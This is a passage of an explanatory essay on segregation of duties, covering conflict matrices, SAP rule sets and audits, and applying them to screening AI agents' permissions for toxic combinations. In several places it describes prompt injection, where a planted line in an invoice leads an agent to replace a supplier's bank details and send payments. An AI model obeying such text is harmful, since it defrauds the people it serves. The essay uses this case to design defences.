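# Screening AI agents for dangerous combinations of permissions

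## What is segregation of duties, and why compare it with an agent's tools?

Segregation of duties (SoD) is the rule that no single actor may hold all the powers needed to commit and conceal an error or fraud. It is part of internal control, the set of procedures an organization uses to guard its assets and keep its accounts accurate. Accountants apply the rule to employees, and many companies use software to find staff whose permissions break it. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. They also receive permissions, such as permission to read a mailbox or send a payment, so a reviewer might be able to screen those permissions for dangerous combinations in the same way.

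The standard example is a clerk in accounts payable. One permission lets the clerk create a vendor by entering a supplier's name, address and bank account in the company's records. Another lets the clerk pay vendors' invoices. Somebody has to do both tasks, and each looks ordinary when its permission is reviewed by itself. Creating a vendor record moves no money, and as long as the vendors on file are real suppliers, payments go to firms that the company deals with. But a clerk who holds both permissions can invent a supplier, give it the clerk's own bank account, and pay it.

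Something close to this happened at Amazon. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Kayricka Wortham, an operations manager at a warehouse in Smyrna, Georgia, had the authority to approve both new vendors and the payment of their invoices. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Wortham told subordinates to enter fake vendors in Amazon's system, which they did without knowing the vendors were fake, and Wortham then approved them. Wortham and a colleague in loss prevention submitted invoices in the vendors' names, and Wortham approved the payments. The scheme used more than 30 invented companies, and Amazon paid about $9.4 million of the $10.6 million claimed, according to *Ex-Amazon contractor gets 16 years in prison in $10M Atlanta fraud* (Manins, 2026), which covered the second ringleader's sentencing.

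### The four duties

Auditors sort operations on an asset into four classes, called duties. Ferroni (2022) describes them in *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide*, written for ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors. Authorization means approving transactions that affect the asset. Custody means being responsible for the asset itself, as when somebody ships goods or receives customers' payments. Recording means making the records, and verification means checking later that somebody authorized the transactions and that the records match what came in or went out.

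Dividing these duties makes theft harder to conceal. A cashier can always steal some of the cash, but if someone else keeps the books, the cash won't match the books and somebody will notice. A cashier who also keeps the books can hide the theft by changing the records to match the remaining cash.

Sources differ on how strictly to divide the duties. Ferroni's basic rule is one duty per actor. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets the control standards for federal agencies, is less strict. Its *Federal Internal Control Standards* aims only to prevent any one individual from controlling every key aspect of a transaction. Ferroni's earlier article, *Implementing Segregation of Duties* (2016), explains that the list originally had three duties and that verification was added later. The article also accepts one person both recording and holding an asset, provided that somebody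 else authorizes or verifies the work. This kind of independent check is a compensating control, which auditors accept when an organization cannot remove a conflict.

Duties conflict only when they involve the same asset. In Ferroni's example of a procurement process, the purchasing department both authorizes purchase requests and records purchase orders. These duties don't conflict, because a request and an order are different assets.

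This is awkward to apply to Wortham. Approving a vendor and approving an invoice are both authorizations, and a vendor record and an invoice are different assets. A reviewer who went by the four labels alone might have passed the pair, unless they counted the release of payment as custody of the money. The combination was dangerous because once Wortham had approved a fake vendor, Amazon's system would accept a false invoice from it. The four duties are more useful for explaining why a combination is dangerous than for finding one, and the rule sets that companies use in practice name concrete tasks, such as maintaining vendors and paying invoices.

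### Two keys, least privilege and roles

Computer security has its own version of segregation of duties, called separation of privilege. It is one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle holds that a lock that needs two keys is better than one that needs a single key, because the owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organizations. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information once the keys are separated. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

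The next principle on their list was least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. People often confuse this with segregation of duties, and the two do overlap, but least privilege compares a person's permissions with the person's job, while segregation of duties compares the permissions with one another. Suppose a clerk at a small firm is employed both to set up vendors and to pay them. The clerk has only the permissions the job needs, so least privilege is satisfied, but the clerk can still pay an invented supplier. To prevent that, the owner has to change the job or add a check. A payments clerk who can also read the marketing plans has more access than the job needs but no SoD conflict, and removing the extra permission solves the problem.

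Most early work on computer security served the military, whose chief worry was secrecy. Businesses worry at least as much about integrity, meaning that data should change only in authorized ways. David Clark and David Wilson made this argument in 1987 and proposed a model in which each user may run only certain programs on certain data. The system must assign these permissions so that duties stay separate. Businesses were already separating duties in practice. Nash and Poland described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions whose sensible policy included separation of duty, and showed that it met neither the US military's criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

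The version most companies would recognize today came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) proposed giving people permissions through roles. An administrator decides which transactions a role includes (a pharmacist may dispense drugs but not prescribe them) and which people hold the role. Nobody can pass a permission on to a colleague. NIST traces its model of role-based access control to this paper, and the approach became an American national standard in 2004.

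### Static and dynamic separation

Roles make it easy to define a conflict. Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe separation of duty as a rule that, for certain sets of transactions, no individual may execute all the transactions in a set. Their example is initiating and authorizing a payment. They distinguish two ways of enforcing the rule.

Static separation limits the combinations of transactions that a person's roles may permit. In their notation, RA(s) is the set of roles that a person *s* may take on, and TA(r) is the set of transactions open to role *r*. The union of TA(r) over every role in RA(s), written here as P(s), is everything that *s* could ever do. If C is a set of conflicting transactions, static separation requires that no person's P(s) contain all of C. The rule covers all of a person's roles because checking only the one in use would miss somebody who initiates a payment in one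 role, then switches and authorizes it in another.

Dynamic separation restricts who does what on each transaction. The same person may hold both roles, but the initiator and the authorizer of any one payment must be different people. Ferroni describes two employees who each record and authorize accounts receivable, swapping roles from one account to the next. Both employees violate a static rule, but they comply with a dynamic one as long as neither does both tasks for the same account.

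Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought that a static rule could be too rigid for business and cost more than the losses it prevents. But a reviewer can check it from a list of roles and permissions before anyone has done anything, which is a large advantage. A dynamic rule needs a system that monitors the work as it happens and identifies each actor. Screening an agent's permissions before deployment applies a static rule, so it is just as convenient and just as rigid.

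### Agents, tools and prompt injection

An agent works in a loop. Its language model reads the task, chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until the task is complete. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading an inbox or sending a payment. A skill is a packaged procedure, often with instructions and code, that the agent can load and run. For example, a skill for taking on a new supplier might tell the agent which forms to request and include a script that checks the tax number. The agent's permission set is everything it may do in one deployment. It covers the agent's tools, the scope of each (such as a single mailbox, or payments up to $5,000), and the data they reach.

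Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly follows an instruction in material it reads. Suppose an invoice contains an instruction, in tiny type, to replace the supplier's bank details with new ones. The instruction has no authority, since it comes from whoever wrote the invoice. But a language model receives its owner's instructions and the invoice as the same kind of text, so it may act on the instruction as though the owner had written it.

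An agent that reads invoices, edits vendor records and sends payments is in much the same position as the clerk. Each of its tools is useful and, with sensible limits, acceptable, but together they form a toxic combination, a set of separately acceptable permissions that enable serious harm when one actor holds them all. Ferraiolo and Kuhn wrote that fraud becomes possible through "collaboration between various job related capabilities", a description that fits an agent as well as a person. Ferroni applies the four duties to software development and finds that developers should not also run the live system, because whoever runs it has custody of it. A coding agent that can both write a change and release it has the powers of both developer and operator.

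*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is not enough for agents, for much the same reason. Each permission in a chain can look harmless while the whole configuration creates a risk that reviewing permissions one at a time misses. Parisel also describes an agent that cannot open sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. This argument slightly understates the value of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommended partly because it reduces interactions among privileged programs. It rests on a formal model and an illustrative example, so it gives a reason to examine combinations but does not measure how often they cause harm.

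### Where the comparison may break

The textbook case for segregation of duties involves an employee who is tempted to steal. An agent doesn't stand to gain money, and goes wrong because somebody has hijacked it, for instance through prompt injection, or because it has made a mistake. The comparison is still useful because the older sources did not rely on temptation alone. Saltzer and Schroeder listed accident and deception alongside breach of trust, and GAO names error along with misuse and fraud. In the Amazon case, the subordinates whom a manager deceived into entering fake vendors resemble a hijacked agent more than Wortham does.

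Motive matters more for the remedy. Dividing a task between two people works in part because a dishonest employee must find a willing partner, and the partner may refuse or report the plan. GAO acknowledges that collusion can still defeat the control. Two agents built on the same language model might both follow the same planted instruction without one having to recruit the other, or the second might detect what the first missed. Experiments are needed to determine which is more common.

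Agents can also act much faster than employees. GAO distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an unwanted event, from detective controls, which find it afterwards, and notes that the value of a detective control depends on timely correction. Verification is often a detective control. A monthly reconciliation may be quick enough for a clerk who slips in one false invoice a week, but it would be little use against an agent that could pay several hundred in an afternoon. If agents do fail at that pace, safety depends more on limiting the permissions they are given.

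The hardest difference to handle may be that an agent can chain its tools in ways nobody planned. Ferroni's method begins with a description of who does what in a process, and in what order. The analyst then looks for conflicts among those activities. This is reasonable where employees follow a written procedure, but an agent often has only a goal and a set of tools, and works out the order itself. A step may even change what the agent can do next, since, as Parisel points out, an agent may approve a privilege elevation or hand a task to another agent.

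Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of this problem in 1975. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could get access to a certain file, they wrote, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. A reviewer would have to ask the same series of questions about an agent whose tools include approving access requests, because the agent's listed permissions might not show all the access it could obtain.

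## How are segregation-of-duties rule sets built and audited?

Companies build a segregation-of-duties rule set in two stages. People who know the business decide which tasks one person should not combine, and technical staff then work out which permissions in the company's software allow each task. Auditors have to look at both stages, since a sensible list of conflicts is of little use if the technical staff missed many of the permissions that allow someone to make a payment.

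### From a process to a conflict matrix

Ferroni's 2022 guide explains how to build a conflict matrix in five steps, using procurement as its example. The analyst first identifies the actors, who may be individuals or whole departments. In the example, they are the requestor (whoever wants something bought), the board of directors, the purchasing department, the chief executive and accounts payable.

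The second step is to list the activities in each part of the process: managing purchasing plans, requesting a purchase, selecting a vendor and managing the purchase order. The third step gives each activity one of the four duty labels. Drafting a purchasing plan and submitting it to the board are both recording. The same actor does both to the same plan, so Ferroni merges them into one row. One recording activity is enough to reveal any conflict with approving the plan, and merging rows keeps the tables much smaller.

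In the fourth step the analyst enters the *n* activities as both the rows and the columns of a spreadsheet, and a formula puts an X in every cell where the row's duty differs from the column's. The resulting matrix is symmetrical and no activity conflicts with itself, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to examine. The table below uses four activities adapted from Ferroni's example. The requestor submits a purchase request, and the purchasing department does everything else. The table also shows whether the two activities in each pair involve the same asset, which the formula ignores.

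| | Check request (authorization) | Record order (recording) | Send order (custody) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit request (recording) | X, same asset | no X | X, different assets |
| Check request (authorization) | | X, different assets | X, different assets |
| Record order (recording) | | | X, same asset |

Five of the six pairs get an X, but only two of them involve the same asset. Different actors normally submit and check a request. But if the purchasing department wants something for itself, it would check its own request, and Ferroni recommends a separate procedure for that case. Recording and sending an order is more serious, because the purchasing department does both and nobody else sees the order before it reaches the supplier.

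In the full matrix, the board and the chief executive are compatible because both only authorize. The chief executive could in theory request a purchase and then approve it, so the chief executive's purchase requests also need their own procedure. The purchasing department is incompatible with every other actor and possibly with itself, which Ferroni finds unsurprising because the process centers on purchasing.

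The fifth step is remediation. The analyst can ignore an X if the two duties fall on different assets. For the purchase order, Ferroni suggests that the requestor sign it before it goes out, which adds an authorization by someone else, or that an independent auditor check orders afterwards, which adds a verification. The department keeps all its duties either way.

The conflicts that appear in the matrix depend heavily on how finely the analyst describes the process. Ferroni's 2016 article gives the example of an accountant who checks an invoice against the order before passing it to a manager. In a detailed description, that check looks like a verification duty on top of the accountant's other duty, and the matrix fills with conflicts that are only formal. Ferroni found that simplifying the description first worked better than keeping every activity and labeling the formal conflicts. However,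 the simplified description no longer matched the company's approved process documents, and the analyst could leave out something important.

### Why the asset matters

A cashier who also keeps the cash book can hide a theft of cash. Keeping the inventory of office chairs would not help the cashier hide it, because entries about chairs cannot explain missing cash. For this reason, the analyst can dismiss most of the X's in a matrix, and Ferroni thinks checking every actor against every activity in a large company would be meaningless as well as impractical.

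Ferroni also uses processes as a boundary. In an example from the 2016 article, a manager authorizes payments on certain accounts and uses the same data to draft a report for executives. Paying and reporting are separate processes, but they share an asset, so the manager could authorize an improper payment and then leave it out of the report. Ferroni accepts this arrangement only if someone independently checks both the payments and the report.

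Ferroni acknowledges that these boundaries create a risk, because two assets that look different may really be one. The Amazon fraud is a harder case, since it combined approvals of two assets that are different. In *An Activity-Based Model for Separation of Duty*, Colantonio, Di Pietro and Ocello (2008) explain that permissions on distinct objects can conflict because work on one object can affect related objects. They recommend drawing a wider boundary, usually around all the data that an application uses. A vendor record and an invoice in the same accounting system then fall inside one boundary, and the two approvals count as a conflict, provided that somebody has listed them as conflicting.

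### From the matrix to rules that software can check

A matrix might show that maintaining vendors conflicts with paying them. To search for people who can do both, software also needs to know which permissions let a person maintain a vendor. SAP, a German company whose programs handle accounting, purchasing and payroll for many large firms, sells a product for this called SAP Access Control. SAP PRESS's *Rulesets in SAP Access Control* describes the four kinds of object in its rule sets:

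- A permission is a detailed authorization, such as the right to change a certain kind of record.
- An action is an operation that a user can start, usually by means of a transaction code. ME21N creates a purchase order, for example, and ME22N changes one.
- A function is a business task, such as maintaining purchase orders, together with all the actions that can carry it out and the permissions that each action requires.
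- A segregation-of-duties risk is a combination of two or more functions that one person should not hold.

If a risk consists of functions F₁, F₂, …, Fₖ, the software reports that a person *s* has the conflict when each of these functions contains at least one action that works for *s*. An action works for *s* if P(s), which again stands for everything that *s* could ever do, contains the action and all the permissions it requires.

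The word "working" excludes a lot of harmless access. SAP PRESS's example is transaction SU01, which manages user accounts. The rule counts it only if the person also has at least one of the activity values for creating, changing, locking or deleting accounts. Somebody who can open the transaction but only view accounts doesn't meet the condition.

Listing all the actions in a function matters because there is often more than one way to do a task. The same is true of agents. An agent with a payment tool and a web browser logged in to the company's bank has two ways to send money, so a rule that named only the payment tool would miss the browser.

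Before analyzing anyone's access, the software expands each risk into rules, one for every combination of actions. SAP PRESS gives the example of the risk "Maintain Purchase Orders versus Manage Goods Receipt". Each function has two actions, so pairing one action from each produces 2 × 2 = 4 rules. Two functions with 12 and 9 actions would produce 108 rules, not counting the different permission values that each action might need.

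The number of rules grows faster when a risk has three functions. SAP's documentation describes one whose functions have 21, 46 and 34 actions. Across three systems, it produces 21 × 46 × 34 × 3 = 98,532 rules. The same page gives a total of 20 rules for two functions of five actions each on two systems, but this appears to be a mistake, since 5 × 5 × 2 is 50. SAP allows at most 1,679,615 rules per risk and reports an error beyond that.

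According to alessandr0, a contributor to SAP's community site, the software generates these rules automatically and numbers them by level. For example, F001 is the risk that somebody might maintain a fictitious ledger account and hide the activity through postings, F001001 is one combination of actions within that risk, and F00100101 adds a combination of permissions. After anyone changes a risk or a function, the company must regenerate the rules, or the analysis won't use the change. An auditor who reads only the list of risks could therefore be reading something different from what the software checks.

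SAP Access Control can also take the asset into account, but doesn't by default. Suppose a clerk can post vendor invoices for one subsidiary and change vendor records for another. The standard analysis reports a conflict, although the clerk can't do both for the same subsidiary. A company can prevent such false alarms by adding what SAP calls organizational rules. SAP PRESS recommends adding them only for individual risks, partly because they can slow the analysis down. Ferroni's analyst also starts with too many conflicts and dismisses some, but with SAP Access Control somebody has to write a rule for each kind of dismissal.

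SAP also has critical actions and critical permissions, which are dangerous enough on their own that the software reports them individually. A company therefore screens individual permissions and combinations in the same analysis, because it needs both checks.

### Who decides what goes into the rules

SAP's *Building a Rule Set*, a lesson for the product's administrators, has the owner of each business process identify risks with experts on that process. Senior officers help where a risk crosses departments. After more detailed workshops to review each risk, security administrators and technical staff enter the risks into the system.

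Payroll is the lesson's main example. A person who can process the payroll can raise their own pay if they can also change salary data, enter false working hours or change their own benefits. The lesson also says that a company should separate the steps of the payroll run itself: simulating it, releasing it, running it for real, preparing the bank transfers and creating the payment file. The process owner identifies these conflicts by asking how somebody might profit from each step, without using the duty labels.

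Companies can start from the rule sets that SAP supplies for its own products. SAP bases these on its own and its clients' experience and calls them a template to adapt. SAP PRESS recommends leaving the supplied risks and functions unchanged and adding the company's own under names that begin with a reserved letter such as Z. The company can then load SAP's updates and compare its version with the standard one. The comparison also makes an auditor's job easier because it shows what the company has added.

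### Defining conflicts between activities

Many companies define conflicts between roles, but Colantonio and colleagues show that users can get around such rules. Suppose a company declares roles r₁ and r₂ mutually exclusive, but a third role, r₃, contains the same permissions as r₂. Someone can then hold r₁ and r₃ and do everything that r₁ and r₂ together would allow. Defining conflicts between permissions would prevent this. But a large organization can have hundreds of thousands of permissions, and few people understand both the business and the software well enough to compare those permissions.

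Colantonio and colleagues instead define conflicts between activities. A large organization typically has a few hundred activities, each close to what SAP calls a function. Each activity has one or more groups of permissions, and a person can perform it if they hold every permission in at least one group. In one of the paper's examples, a person can perform activity a₂ with permissions p₂ and p₄, or with p₃ and p₄. Business staff decide which activities conflict, IT staff decide which permissions support each activity, and software works out the conflicting permissions, roles and users.

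A constraint in this model is a pair ⟨A, n⟩, where A is a set of activities and *n* is a whole number of at least 2. It means that nobody may be able to perform *n* or more of the activities in A. If Act(s) is the set of activities that P(s) makes possible, the condition for every person *s* is

|A ∩ Act(s)| ≤ n − 1.

The number *n* limits how many activities each person may perform, and this implies a minimum number of people. If each person can perform at most n − 1 of the activities in A, performing all of them takes at least |A|/(n − 1) people, rounded up. Suppose A contains creating a vendor, approving an invoice and releasing a payment. With n = 2, each person may perform only one of them, so the work takes three people. With n = 3, each person may perform at most two, so two people are enough.

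Whoever writes the rule chooses *n* by judging how many members of A are dangerous together. If only the complete set is dangerous, n should equal |A|, and A is then a minimal toxic combination, meaning it stops being toxic if any member is removed. A risk in SAP Access Control always has this form, because the software reports it only when a person can perform every function in it. To forbid any two of three tasks in SAP, a company would need three separate risks.

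The model also covers the case where a single permission allows two conflicting activities, such as access to an application function that both creates and approves invoices. Colantonio and colleagues call this an illegal permission. Anyone who holds it has the conflict, so dividing permissions among people cannot solve the problem, and the company has to change the application or find some other check.

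A test of the model covered a large private company with 90,287 users, 16,755 roles, 12,314 permissions and 67 applications. Business staff drew up a tree of 298 activities and marked 437 pairs as conflicting. IT staff recorded 42,515 links between activities and permissions, dividing the work among the application owners, none of whom handled more than about a thousand links. The model used these inputs to derive about 4 million conflicting pairs of roles, 4,555 roles that contained a conflict by themselves, and 2,566 illegal permissions. It identified 7,047 users, or nearly 8%, who could perform conflicting activities.

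The saving in effort is real but somewhat hypothetical, since no company would have listed 4 million pairs of roles by hand. I think the division of labor is the more useful result, because each group only had to answer questions it understood. The test does not show that the 437 pairs were the right ones. A tree of 298 activities contains more than 44,000 possible pairs, and the business staff picked about 1% of them on their own judgment. They also considered only pairs to simplify the task, so the company never used the model's ability to describe larger combinations.

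### A rule set that covers several systems

The company in that test treated each application as a separate domain because its applications did not use the same data. Many organizations can't do this. Pandya (2022), in *Benefits and Challenges of Implementing Cross-System SoD Monitoring Using SAP GRC*, describes a development bank whose staff used SAP for finance and procurement and other systems for treasury management, loan funds and currency. They also used SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. A person's access could be harmless within each system but dangerous when combined across two of them.

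Before the project, staff looked for these combinations by taking an access report from every system and comparing the reports one user at a time. The bank considered buying software that connected to all the systems but found it too expensive. It already had SAP's access-control software, which can analyze outside systems if somebody supplies the data. But it lacked a rule set for those systems, because SAP's rules covered only its own financial and procurement systems.

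The bank's project team built a rule set from the bottom up. It first listed every permission in each system. It then documented each distinct function that those permissions allowed, such as creating a vendor or processing a payment. Finally, it drew up a master list of risks from the possible combinations of functions. Ferroni works in the opposite direction, from a description of the process to the permissions. The bank's approach is useful when nobody has written down how people work across several systems. It also suits agents, which may not follow a written process at all. The drawback is that somebody has to consider many combinations that no ordinary job would involve.

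The team put the rules and the users' access data into 11 files and loaded them into SAP, correcting some data errors. The project took about ten months and involved a risk manager, an analyst, an SAP security expert and the administrators of the bank's financial applications. Pandya considers it a success because it replaced manual comparison and avoided the cost of new software, but he does not report how many conflicts it found or whether it prevented any losses.

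### What the law requires

In the United States, companies do much of this work because of section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The section, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*, requires a public company's annual report to contain an internal control report. In that report, management must accept responsibility for adequate internal controls over financial reporting and assess how effective they were at the end of the fiscal year. Section 404 does not mention segregation of duties, but a company would struggle to call its controls effective if the same clerk could create vendors and pay them with nobody checking.

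Section 404(b) also requires the company's outside auditor to attest to management's assessment. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7262* lists the exemptions, which cover emerging growth companies and companies too small to count as "accelerated filers". The auditor follows *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). An amended version takes effect on December 15, 2026.

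In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to require this attestation only from companies whose publicly held shares had been worth at least $2 billion for two consecutive years, according to Goodwin Procter's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*. The National Law Review reported the SEC's estimate that 19.2% of about 6,000 companies would still need it, though these account for 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares. Managers of the exempt companies would still have to assess their own controls, because the exemption covers only the auditor's attestation.

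### How auditors test whether the rules are complete

GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (FISCAM, 2026) describes how to audit segregation of duties in US federal agencies' computer systems. The auditor asks whether the organization has identified its incompatible duties, separates them where possible, and has other controls where it can't.

To judge whether the list of incompatible duties is complete, the auditor interviews staff and reads the organization's policies, job descriptions and conflict matrices. The auditor checks whether the list covers the business functions that matter to the audit, such as billing, purchasing, cash disbursements and payroll, and the duties within them, such as initiating and approving a transaction. The list should also explain why each pair is incompatible, so that the departments concerned understand the risk. Somebody should have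 reviewed it recently and updated it for changes in the organization, its operations or its technology. An organization that kept adding tools to an agent would have to repeat this review often.

GAO applies the same test to IT staff. It lists 19 duties that might be incompatible, from programming and testing to network administration and log monitoring. For instance, administrators should not maintain the logging software or review its reports, since the logs may be the only record of what an administrator has done.

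These procedures can catch omissions that an experienced auditor would notice, such as a matrix with no row for payroll. They can't show that the list contains every dangerous combination, because the auditor can check it only against knowledge of the business and some standard examples. GAO presents the procedures as illustrations and leaves the auditor to judge which ones an audit needs.

The auditor must also establish that the systems enforce the list, by examining both the roles that users hold and the workflows that route transactions for approval. Well-designed roles do not help if users can change the workflow and skip the approval.

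### Analysis by role and by user

The City of College Station's *Audit of Segregation of Duties within ERP Role-Based Access* (2024) examined the system the Texas city uses for accounting, purchasing and payroll, which had 470 active users and 258 roles. The auditors compared permissions with ISACA's list of conflicting tasks and found that 44 roles and 128 users had at least one conflict.

A conflict can occur inside one role or between roles. A conflict inside a role affects everyone who holds it, so analyzing roles first can remove many users' conflicts with one correction. But a user can also hold two roles that have no internal conflicts but conflict with each other, and only an analysis by user will find that. SAP Access Control runs both kinds of analysis for the same reason. An auditor who approved all 258 roles separately would have missed any conflicts between them.

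The figure of 128 users probably overstates how many could have committed fraud. In the city's system, a user might have permission to perform an action but no access to the menu that opens the application, or might need someone else's approval to complete the change. The auditors focused on permissions and looked at these other limits only when necessary.

Staff could plainly have exploited some of the conflicts, though. Certain finance staff could change a vendor's bank details and approve the change themselves. The auditors recommended either preventing people who approve vendors from editing them or requiring a second approver, and warned that this might slow the staff down. Another permission, Payroll Superuser, let its holders perform both personnel and payroll functions, so they could have invented an employee and paid the salary. Colantonio and colleagues would call this an illegal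 permission. The City of College Station found it hard to remove without disrupting the payroll because of the limits of its software.

### Checking changes before they happen

Audits review access that people already have, but conflicts are easiest to fix before anyone grants the access. SAP Access Control can simulate a change, such as adding a role to a user, and report the conflicts it would create. Its Risk Terminator component runs this check automatically when an administrator assigns or edits a role. A company can set Risk Terminator to report the conflict or prevent the change. SAP's documentation for an earlier version lists Risk Terminator's options as off by default, so an auditor should check whether they are on.

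A simulation can mislead if it considers each request by itself. *GRC Risk Analysis Functionality Lessons Learnt* (2015), a post on SAP's blog site, gives the example of a user who wants to approve purchase requests and release blocked invoices, a combination the company's rules rate as high risk. The user can submit two separate access requests, each of which passes. SAP's remedy is a setting called One User Request Per System. Any screening method should therefore test the access a person would end up with, including any still awaiting approval.

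Anyone who can edit the rules can hide a conflict without changing anyone's access. SAP's software can therefore log changes to each risk and function and, if the company configures an approval step, send each new or edited one to an approver before it takes effect. The development bank used its existing change-management process for the same purpose. An auditor would want to see the log as well as the current rules, so they can ask why an action was removed from a function shortly before the audit.

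### Compensating controls

Organizations leave many conflicts in place, sometimes because a small office has too few people to divide the work or because the software doesn't allow it. They then rely on compensating controls, such as having a supervisor review the transactions or someone read the logs afterwards. The implementation in Ferroni's 2016 article listed more than 80 potential conflicts and their compensating controls. A long list may only mean that someone has looked carefully, rather than that the company is badly run. The company's safety depends on whether the controls work.

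GAO expects an auditor to check that each exception to the rules has recently reviewed documentation. The documentation should describe the exception's effect accurately enough for senior managers to judge the risk, give the status of each compensating control, and show that the right person approved the exception. The auditor then checks whether the controls work in practice and whether management knowingly accepted any remaining risk.

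At the development bank, business managers had to name a control for each risk, and the bank recorded the risks and controls in a matrix. SAP Access Control keeps a similar catalog, from which a reviewer can assign a control to a conflict. Reviewers may be tempted to assign a control, clear the warning and forget about it. A Mastering SAP article on an older version of the software describes one safeguard, an alert when the people responsible for a control fail to run its reports as often as they should.

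### Access held and access used

Everything so far concerns what people could do. A person who holds two conflicting permissions may never have used either, and the 7,047 users in Colantonio and colleagues' test had only the potential to do something wrong. An auditor needs activity records to find out what people have done.

Mastering SAP describes a version of SAP's software that could raise an alert when a user actually performed two conflicting actions. The development bank's risk managers similarly used the results of their analysis to monitor what users with conflicts did in each system. Knowing who has performed both actions narrows an auditor's search considerably. If a clerk has both created vendors and paid invoices, the auditor can check whether any of those invoices came from vendors the clerk created. A dynamic rule would have applied the same test at the time.

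Usage records also help to correct permissions. In Ferroni's 2016 project, analysts compared people's permissions with how they were meant to use the company's systems under its procedures. Where the two differed, either somebody had too much access or the procedure was out of date.

But lack of use is weak evidence that a permission is safe to keep, and if nobody seems to need the permission, it is a good reason to remove it. An employee who has ignored a permission for years may start using it after running into debt, and an agent that has never used its payment tool may do so the first time it reads a planted instruction. Auditors therefore treat conflicting permissions as a finding whether or not anyone has used them, and use activity records to decide which findings to investigate first.

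## Where do segregation-of-duties rule sets fail?

A segregation-of-duties rule set can flag conflicts that nobody could exploit and miss exploitable ones. Even a perfect rule set would not stop some frauds, because two people can collude or someone with authority can override the controls. Errors in the rules are easier to fix than these gaps, but reducing false alarms can cause the rules to miss real conflicts.

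### False alarms

A company's first analysis of its staff's access can produce thousands or even millions of conflicts, according to Mastering SAP's *When to Use Organization Rules and Reporting in Compliance Calibrator*, which covers an earlier version of SAP's software. Managers often respond that the reports can't be right. The article's author, an SAP director who had previously installed the software as a customer, writes that most companies find on review that the majority of the conflicts are real. Although this is only one practitioner's experience, it is a good reason to read a long report before dismissing it.

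Some of the conflicts that a rule set flags are false. In SAP PRESS's example, a user posts invoices for one subsidiary (company code 1000) and changes vendor records for another (company code 2000). An organizational rule removes these false alarms by adding the business unit to the condition. In Mastering SAP's example, Jane Doe can enter invoices for two plants that belong to company code 1000, but can pay vendors only for company code 2000. Joe Black can do both for company code 1000. The administrator switches on the organizational fields in the two functions, then writes a rule that limits the conflict to people who can pay vendors for company code 1000 and enter invoices for either plant, so the next report lists only Joe Black.

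The example then adds Billy White, who can do both tasks for company code 3000. If the company has set the software to apply organizational rules in its management reports, the software filters every risk that has at least one such rule. Nobody has written a rule for company code 3000, so Billy White disappears from the report along with Jane Doe. To prevent this, the company needs a rule for every combination of business units in which the conflict could occur, and must add more whenever it opens a plant or buys a subsidiary.

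For this reason companies should use organizational rules sparingly. SAP's *Organization Rules* warns that a badly written rule can filter out too much, and that reporting too many conflicts is much better than reporting too few. It advises companies to write these rules only after they have started correcting conflicts, and only where they have deliberately divided the work by business unit. Mastering SAP adds that many companies wrongly believe they have divided work this way. The rules also rely on a copy of each user's organizational access, which the company should refresh at least weekly.

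Even a correctly written rule works only if the business units are separate. Suppose both subsidiaries use the same record of a supplier's bank details to pay it. Someone who changes those details while working for company code 2000 would also redirect payments from company code 1000, so the original alarm would have been justified. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to know how the system stores the data.

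SAP's *Supplementary Rules* describes a second filter, which an administrator has to turn on. It removes conflicts for users whom another restriction in the system already stops, so it is reliable only if that restriction works. A reviewer might likewise clear an agent because its payment tool is limited to one account, but would have to reconsider if anyone loosened that limit.

### Missing actions and second routes

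A function in a rule set should contain every action that can carry out its task. If the function for maintaining purchase orders omits ME22N, the transaction that changes an existing order, the risk of combining that function with managing goods receipts expands into two rules instead of four. An employee who can change orders and receive goods may then get a clean report, with nothing in it to reveal the mistake. Omissions are even harder to notice in a large function. If two functions should have 12 and 9 actions, leaving out one of the 12 removes only 9 of the 108 rules.

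A company can easily omit transactions its own programmers wrote from its rule set, because SAP's standard rules can't include them. SAPinsider's *Ensuring SoD Library Quality* says that customers are ultimately responsible for the thoroughness of their rules, even though SAP supplies a baseline. It also says that the IT department runs the software, while most of the people who benefit from the monitoring work on the business side. A programmer who writes a quicker way to change vendors' bank details might not know that the rule set exists, and the process owner might never hear about the new transaction. One remedy is to block each new program until somebody assigns it to a function or records why it doesn't belong in one.

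Rule sets can also miss a second way to do the same task. A clerk who can't open the vendor screen might still be able to upload a file of vendor changes or edit the underlying table. An analyst who lists only the screens that staff normally use will miss both. It is safer to start from the result, such as a change to the account that a payment goes to, and identify the operations that can produce it. That takes technical knowledge that a process owner may not have, and the list of operations can change with every software update.

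New conflicts can also arise under correct rules as employees gain access. SAP's *Part #5/5* (2023) observes that organizations define each position's duties but often let an employee's tasks expand, and the employee's authorizations expand with them. Compact (2013), a Dutch magazine on IT and auditing, lists causes of such problems, including failure to update authorizations when the organization changes and confusion over who is allowed to do what. If the rules are complete, repeating the analysis will catch the new conflicts, so the remedy is to run it more often.

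### Matching accounts to people

The development bank described earlier had to write its own rules for the systems that SAP's rule set did not cover. The software also had to match each person's accounts across systems. Pandya reports that some user IDs outside SAP did not follow the bank's standard for unique IDs or did not come from its central directory. The software failed to recognize some of these IDs when the team loaded the data, so the team had to correct the file by hand and reload it.

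Suppose a person *s* has accounts a₁, a₂, …, aₘ, and P(aᵢ) is everything that account aᵢ can do. Then

P(s) = P(a₁) ∪ P(a₂) ∪ … ∪ P(aₘ).

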